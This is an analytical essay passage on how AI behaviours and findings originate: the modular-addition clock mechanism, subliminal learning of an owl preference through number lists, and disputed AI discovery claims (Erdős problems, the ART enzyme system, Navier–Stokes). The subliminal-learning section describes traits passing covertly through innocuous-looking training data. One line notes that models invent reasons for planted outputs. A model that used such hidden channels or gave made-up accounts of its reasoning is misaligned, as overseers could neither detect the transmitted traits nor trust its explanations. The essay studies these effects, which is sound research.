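The clearest known case of composition comes from a network so small that researchers could check all its training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do *modular addition*, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their network had a single layer and used a clock with 113 hours. Each training example contained only two numbers and their sum.

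Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's weights and activity how it found the answers. It represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and looks for the number at the resulting position. To add the angles it uses two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours are 150. The cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are about −0.866 and 0.5. The identities then give

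$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=0\times(-0.866)-(-1)\times0.5=0.5$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=(-1)\times(-0.866)+0\times0.5=0.866$$

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for two o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and two o'clock. Two o'clock itself scores 1, one and three o'clock score 0.866, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

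On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by using several clocks that turn at different speeds. On a clock that turns thirty times as fast, neighbours are about 96 degrees apart and score −0.10. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, so when the network adds up the scores, its total is clearly the highest.

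The network first memorised the training examples and did badly on new sums. The clock method then developed gradually while the network still relied mostly on the memorised answers, and performance on new sums jumped only when the network lost those answers. This gradual development was visible in the network's weights but not in its answers, which alone might have suggested a sudden insight.

The network cannot have absorbed the identities from its data, which contained only sums. The identities were not built in either, because the weights started out random and the same architecture can learn quite different tasks. The sums also did not determine the method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on modular addition may instead learn another method, called the "Pizza" algorithm. The network therefore constructed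 its method from the simple operations its architecture allows.

The network composed a way of calculating, but nothing in it represents the trigonometric identities themselves, just as a person can catch a ball without representing the laws of motion. The circular pattern was also already in the data, because sums that wrap around at 113 behave like positions on a circle. The network found a way to represent that pattern.

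*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a similar method in general language models. These models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched out into a spiral, and appear to add by combining positions on it. This suggests that the clock method is not limited to tiny networks. But it is weaker evidence of composition, because the models' training text includes plenty of trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues could rule out that source by inspecting their data. Nobody can do that here, although it is hard to see how reading about trigonometric identities would lead a model to calculate with them in this way.

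### A preference that passes through numbers

The preference for owls in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) is much harder to classify. The experimenters told a teacher model that it loved owls. A student model then picked up the preference from lists of numbers the teacher had generated, but only if both had started from the same base model.

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$. It writes the number $u+v$, and its liking for owls is $u$. The teacher and student both start with $u=1$ and $v=1$, so they write 2. Suppose that telling the teacher to love owls has the same effect as raising its $u$ to 2, so it now writes 3. Training the student to write 3 raises both of its weights equally, to 1.5, so its liking for owls rises from 1 to 1.5 as a side effect. A student that started with $u=0$ and $v=3$ would already write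 3, so training on the same data wouldn't change its weights, and its liking for owls would stay at 0.

Real models have billions of weights, and researchers have not settled what takes the place of $u$ in them. The mechanism still needs further study, according to Nature Asia's press release for the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026). One group found that the effect disappeared when they left out of the training those numbers in the lists where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's.

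Later work also shows that a shared starting point is not enough for a model to pick up its teacher's preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a restricted correction to them. The *rank* of the correction sets how complicated it can be. Before training, Qwen named the wolf 8.9 percent of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 1 percent of the time with a rank of 2, 50.4 percent with a rank of 32 and 22 percent with a rank of 256. Nief and colleagues found no such effect when they adjusted all the weights freely. A moderately restricted correction seems to reproduce the teacher's habits with numbers through something connected to animals, while a freer one can learn those habits directly.

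The effect also depended on the opening instruction, which told the model it was Qwen. At rank 32, removing that instruction from the test reduced the figure from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. They could not check the original results with OpenAI's models in the same way because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning details.

Each of the three origins only partly fits the student's preference for owls. The preference seems absorbed, because lists from a teacher with no special preference for owls would not have produced it, but the lists never mention owls and do not produce the preference in a model with a different starting point. It also seems built in relative to the final round of training, because the base model supplied the concept of an owl and whatever connects it to numbers, but the base model did not prefer owls nearly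 as strongly. One could also call the preference composed, since the student produced it from what it already had. However, the student did not combine simpler representations as the clock network did, but only became more likely to give an answer it could already give.

The tests give conflicting results for the same reason. A search for matching text would find nothing about owls in the lists. A filter for the word "owl" would remove nothing, so someone relying on it might conclude that the preference was built in, although testing the student before the final training would show that it was not. A perfect attribution method would identify the lists of numbers, but nobody reading them could see their connection to owls.

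The preference can't be divided into a share from the lists and a share from the base model, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its length and a share from its width. It appeared only when a model with the right weights was trained on the lists. The content came from the experimenters, who told the teacher to love owls, and it reached the student through the lists. But the numbers amounted to a preference for owls only in a network that was already arranged in a particular way, whereas Descartes's scheme assumes that what comes from outside already has its content when it arrives, as the idea of the sun was supposed to.

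## Disputed discoveries by AI systems

When a company announces that its AI system has discovered something, outsiders usually have only the result and the company's account of how the system reached it. The experimenters who gave a model its liking for owls, by contrast, knew where it came from. People arguing about a claimed discovery often mix three questions: whether the result was new to the world, whether it was in the system's training data or prompt, and whether the system derived it. These questions can have different answers. A pupil who proves a known theorem without having seen the proof has derived it, even though the result is old. A system may also produce something almost nobody has read by repeating an unpublished draft, without deriving anything.

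### Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, objected that "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved them. GPT-5 had found such papers, and Weil deleted his post.

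So the solutions were not new, and GPT-5 had found them by searching the literature rather than deriving them. The search was still useful, since an old solution can be very hard to find if its author used different terms or mentioned it only in passing. The dispute ended quickly because anyone could read the papers.

AI systems have since solved some Erdős problems for which nobody has found an earlier solution. In other cases, a system produced a proof and somebody then found an older solution in print. The result was therefore not new, but the system may still have derived it. If the two proofs take quite different routes, the system probably did not copy the older one, but if they take the same route, it may have copied, or there may be only one natural way to prove the result.

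### The search that found ART

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and an array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases". Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

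Anthropic's scientists asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, Scripps News reports. The brief directed the agents to uncharacterised partner genes next to the enzyme and did not mention repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, which first appeared in the New York Times, reports that the scientists also supplied five examples of reverse transcriptases but did not describe their exact prompts.

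*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) takes its figures for the search from Anthropic's technical report. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

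ART was discovered during a side investigation, when a supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The second agent loaded the DNA as text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the array with known systems and searched the literature before reporting.

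Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory experiments that the array is transcribed into distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs. So far, the discovery is an arrangement of genes and repeats with no known function.

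Part of that arrangement had already been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described a reverse transcriptase of this kind, and a non-coding region next to it, in a very large phage called MarsHill. Anthropic claims only to have recognised the repeats, connected them with the partner gene and proposed that the three parts form a family of systems.

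### Mestre's account and Anthropic's reply

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He told The New York Times that he first came across the enzymes in 2022, while searching for new reverse transcriptases. He then worked briefly as a consultant for ReNegade Therapeutics. In 2023 the company filed a patent that covers a number of reverse transcriptases, including his, and names him as a co-inventor. His group in Copenhagen nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages that carry them.

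Mestre says his group identified the array and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published the work. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons with Claude, and his colleagues had uploaded further details. He also noticed that Anthropic's agents had retrieved raw data that his group had analysed a year earlier, from a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA in a microbe infected by jumbo phages. His group had told Claude about that analysis too.

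Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the ART system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts.

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of theft. He told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried, that he cannot show the company used his group's research on purpose. He thinks that either information about his work reached the model through training, or the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He currently finds the second explanation more plausible.

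### Whether ART was new

Anthropic's reply concerns published work, and Mestre's claim concerns unpublished work, so both can be true. If Mestre is right, some scientists already knew about ART but had not published it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, partly supports him, saying that his group had talked with Mestre about these systems for years and that "many of us know about these systems". It is unclear from this remark how many of them knew about the repeats, which are the part Anthropic claims.

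The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other material from Mestre, which seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. This is good evidence that he had given Claude information about the subject, but it does not establish whether his jumbotrons and Anthropic's ART match in every part. Independent specialists could decide that by comparing his dated sequences with those in the technical report.

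Two groups can also reach similar findings independently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford University team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

### How the finding could have reached the agents

Mestre's conversations have attracted the most attention as a possible route, which Anthropic directly denied in its statement. Anthropic has the records that would confirm the denial, but no outsider is known to have checked them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that the company used his unpublished work, which leaves the claim unproved but does not show that it is false.

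The statement does not address every other way the information could have reached the model. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so a model could have learned about the enzymes from ReNegade's application without seeing anyone's conversations. That application probably does not describe the array, if Mestre's group recognised it only later. A conference abstract or a thesis in a university archive could also have entered the training data.

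The people who wrote the brief could also have guided the agents to the repeats. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, observed that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing. Experts can steer a search through their choice of enzyme, examples and neighbouring genes, without naming what they hope to find. Anthropic says its researchers gave only initial instructions and did the laboratory work. Nobody has shown that any of them had heard of the repeats beforehand, and without the exact prompts it is hard to judge how much direction the agents had.

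The shared use of the 2022 data, like the extra grace note in George Harrison's song, may be a sign of copying. The strength of this evidence depends on what other data were available. If that experiment was the only public one of its kind, any careful researcher would have used it, and the overlap is very weak evidence. If there were ten equally suitable data sets, an independent search would have picked this one about a tenth of the time, so the overlap would be up to ten times as likely if Mestre's work had guided the agents than if they had searched independently. Mestre allowed that "coincidences happen", since everyone in the field does more or less the same things.

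### Whether the agents derived it

The repeats were in the DNA that the agent read, so it only had to notice them, not remember them. Mestre doubts that this was easy, because the RNA genes of jumbotrons are hard to distinguish from random sequence.

A rough calculation shows why the agent's claim and Mestre's doubt could both be reasonable. Suppose the repeat is 12 letters long and the four letters are equally common. A given 12-letter sequence then appears at a given position by chance once in $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million, tries. In an array of 2,000 letters, even one chance copy is unlikely (about 1 in 8,400), so several exact copies would stand out. But if up to four of the 12 letters may differ, the number of sequences that count as a match is

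$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{12}{i}3^i=46{,}666$$

and we should expect five or six chance matches in the same 2,000 letters. Exact repeats are therefore easy to recognise, while worn ones are easy to miss unless their even spacing gives them away.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the agent noticed the array in this way. The session transcripts show it examining the DNA and recognising the repeats, and the researchers attribute this behaviour to particular internal signals in the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If they are right, the agent made the finding by combining a pattern it saw in the DNA with an idea of CRISPR arrays it had learned from biology texts.

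This evidence is fairly strong for the moment of recognition but much weaker for what led up to it. The agents had to choose that group of enzymes and that stretch of DNA from an enormous number, and a faint memory of a draft could have influenced the choice without appearing in the transcript. Models sometimes invent reasons for words that somebody else planted, so the record of which files the agents opened, and in what order, is more useful here than their comments. The internal signals don't rule out such a memory either, because a model that had read about the array would presumably still respond to repeated DNA.

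Repeating the search from the same brief would show how much the result depended on luck, but would reveal less about where it came from. Suppose a model with no prior exposure to the array finds it in 10 percent of searches. Five new searches would then all miss it 59 percent of the time ($0.9^5$). If exposure to Mestre's drafts would have raised the rate to 50 percent, five misses would happen only 3 percent of the time, so they would favour no exposure by about 19 to 1. If exposure would have raised it only to 15 percent, the ratio would be about 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. Repeat runs that miss the array therefore make a strong memory of it less likely, but they do not rule out a weak one or show that anything except chance guided the successful run.

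Two smaller experiments would be more informative. Researchers could give agents stretches of DNA with invented arrays, which no draft could have described. If the agents notice these as often as the real one, they did not need to remember ART to recognise it. Researchers could also give the original stretch to an older model whose training ended before Mestre's group recognised the repeats. Success would show that a model can recognise the array without his drafts, although failure might only mean that the older model is less capable. Neither experiment would explain why the agents looked where they did. To find that out, researchers would have to compare many complete searches, some with the five original examples and some with others.

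| Question | Records that would help to decide it |
|---|---|
| Was ART new to the world? | Dated papers, patents, theses and talks; Mestre's dated drafts and analyses; an independent comparison of his sequences with Anthropic's |
| Was it in the training data or the prompt? | The model's training sources and their cut-off dates; the dates of Mestre's uploads and what happened to them; the full brief, the five examples and every document the agents could open |
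| Did the agents derive it? | Logs of all 949 sessions, including the ones that led nowhere; all repeat runs; results with invented arrays and with older models |

Mestre could supply some of the records in the first row, but nearly everything in the other two rows belongs to Anthropic. An outside examiner could inspect the confidential parts without publishing them, which would also protect other users' conversations. Attribution methods would be of limited use, because they are better at finding the kind of text a model relied on than at finding one particular draft.

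### The Navier–Stokes complaint

Similar worries followed OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved a long-standing problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Irish Times, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had for some time been using the company's AI to work towards a solution.

Mestre says his group already had the finding, whereas this mathematician was still working towards one. The complete solution could therefore be new even if OpenAI's model had taken an important idea from him. Mathematicians often have the right strategy for years before they can carry out the hardest step, and a system that supplied that step would have derived it and absorbed the rest. He used the company's AI, so his ideas could have reached the model, but this does not show that OpenAI trained the model on his conversations or that the model used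 anything he wrote.

Checking the proof would not answer his complaint, because its validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. To investigate its origin, one would compare the proof step by step with his dated conversations. A standard technique in both would mean little, because any competent mathematician might use it. But if both defined the same unusual auxiliary quantity for the same purpose, that would be a good reason to ask OpenAI whether his conversations were in its training data.
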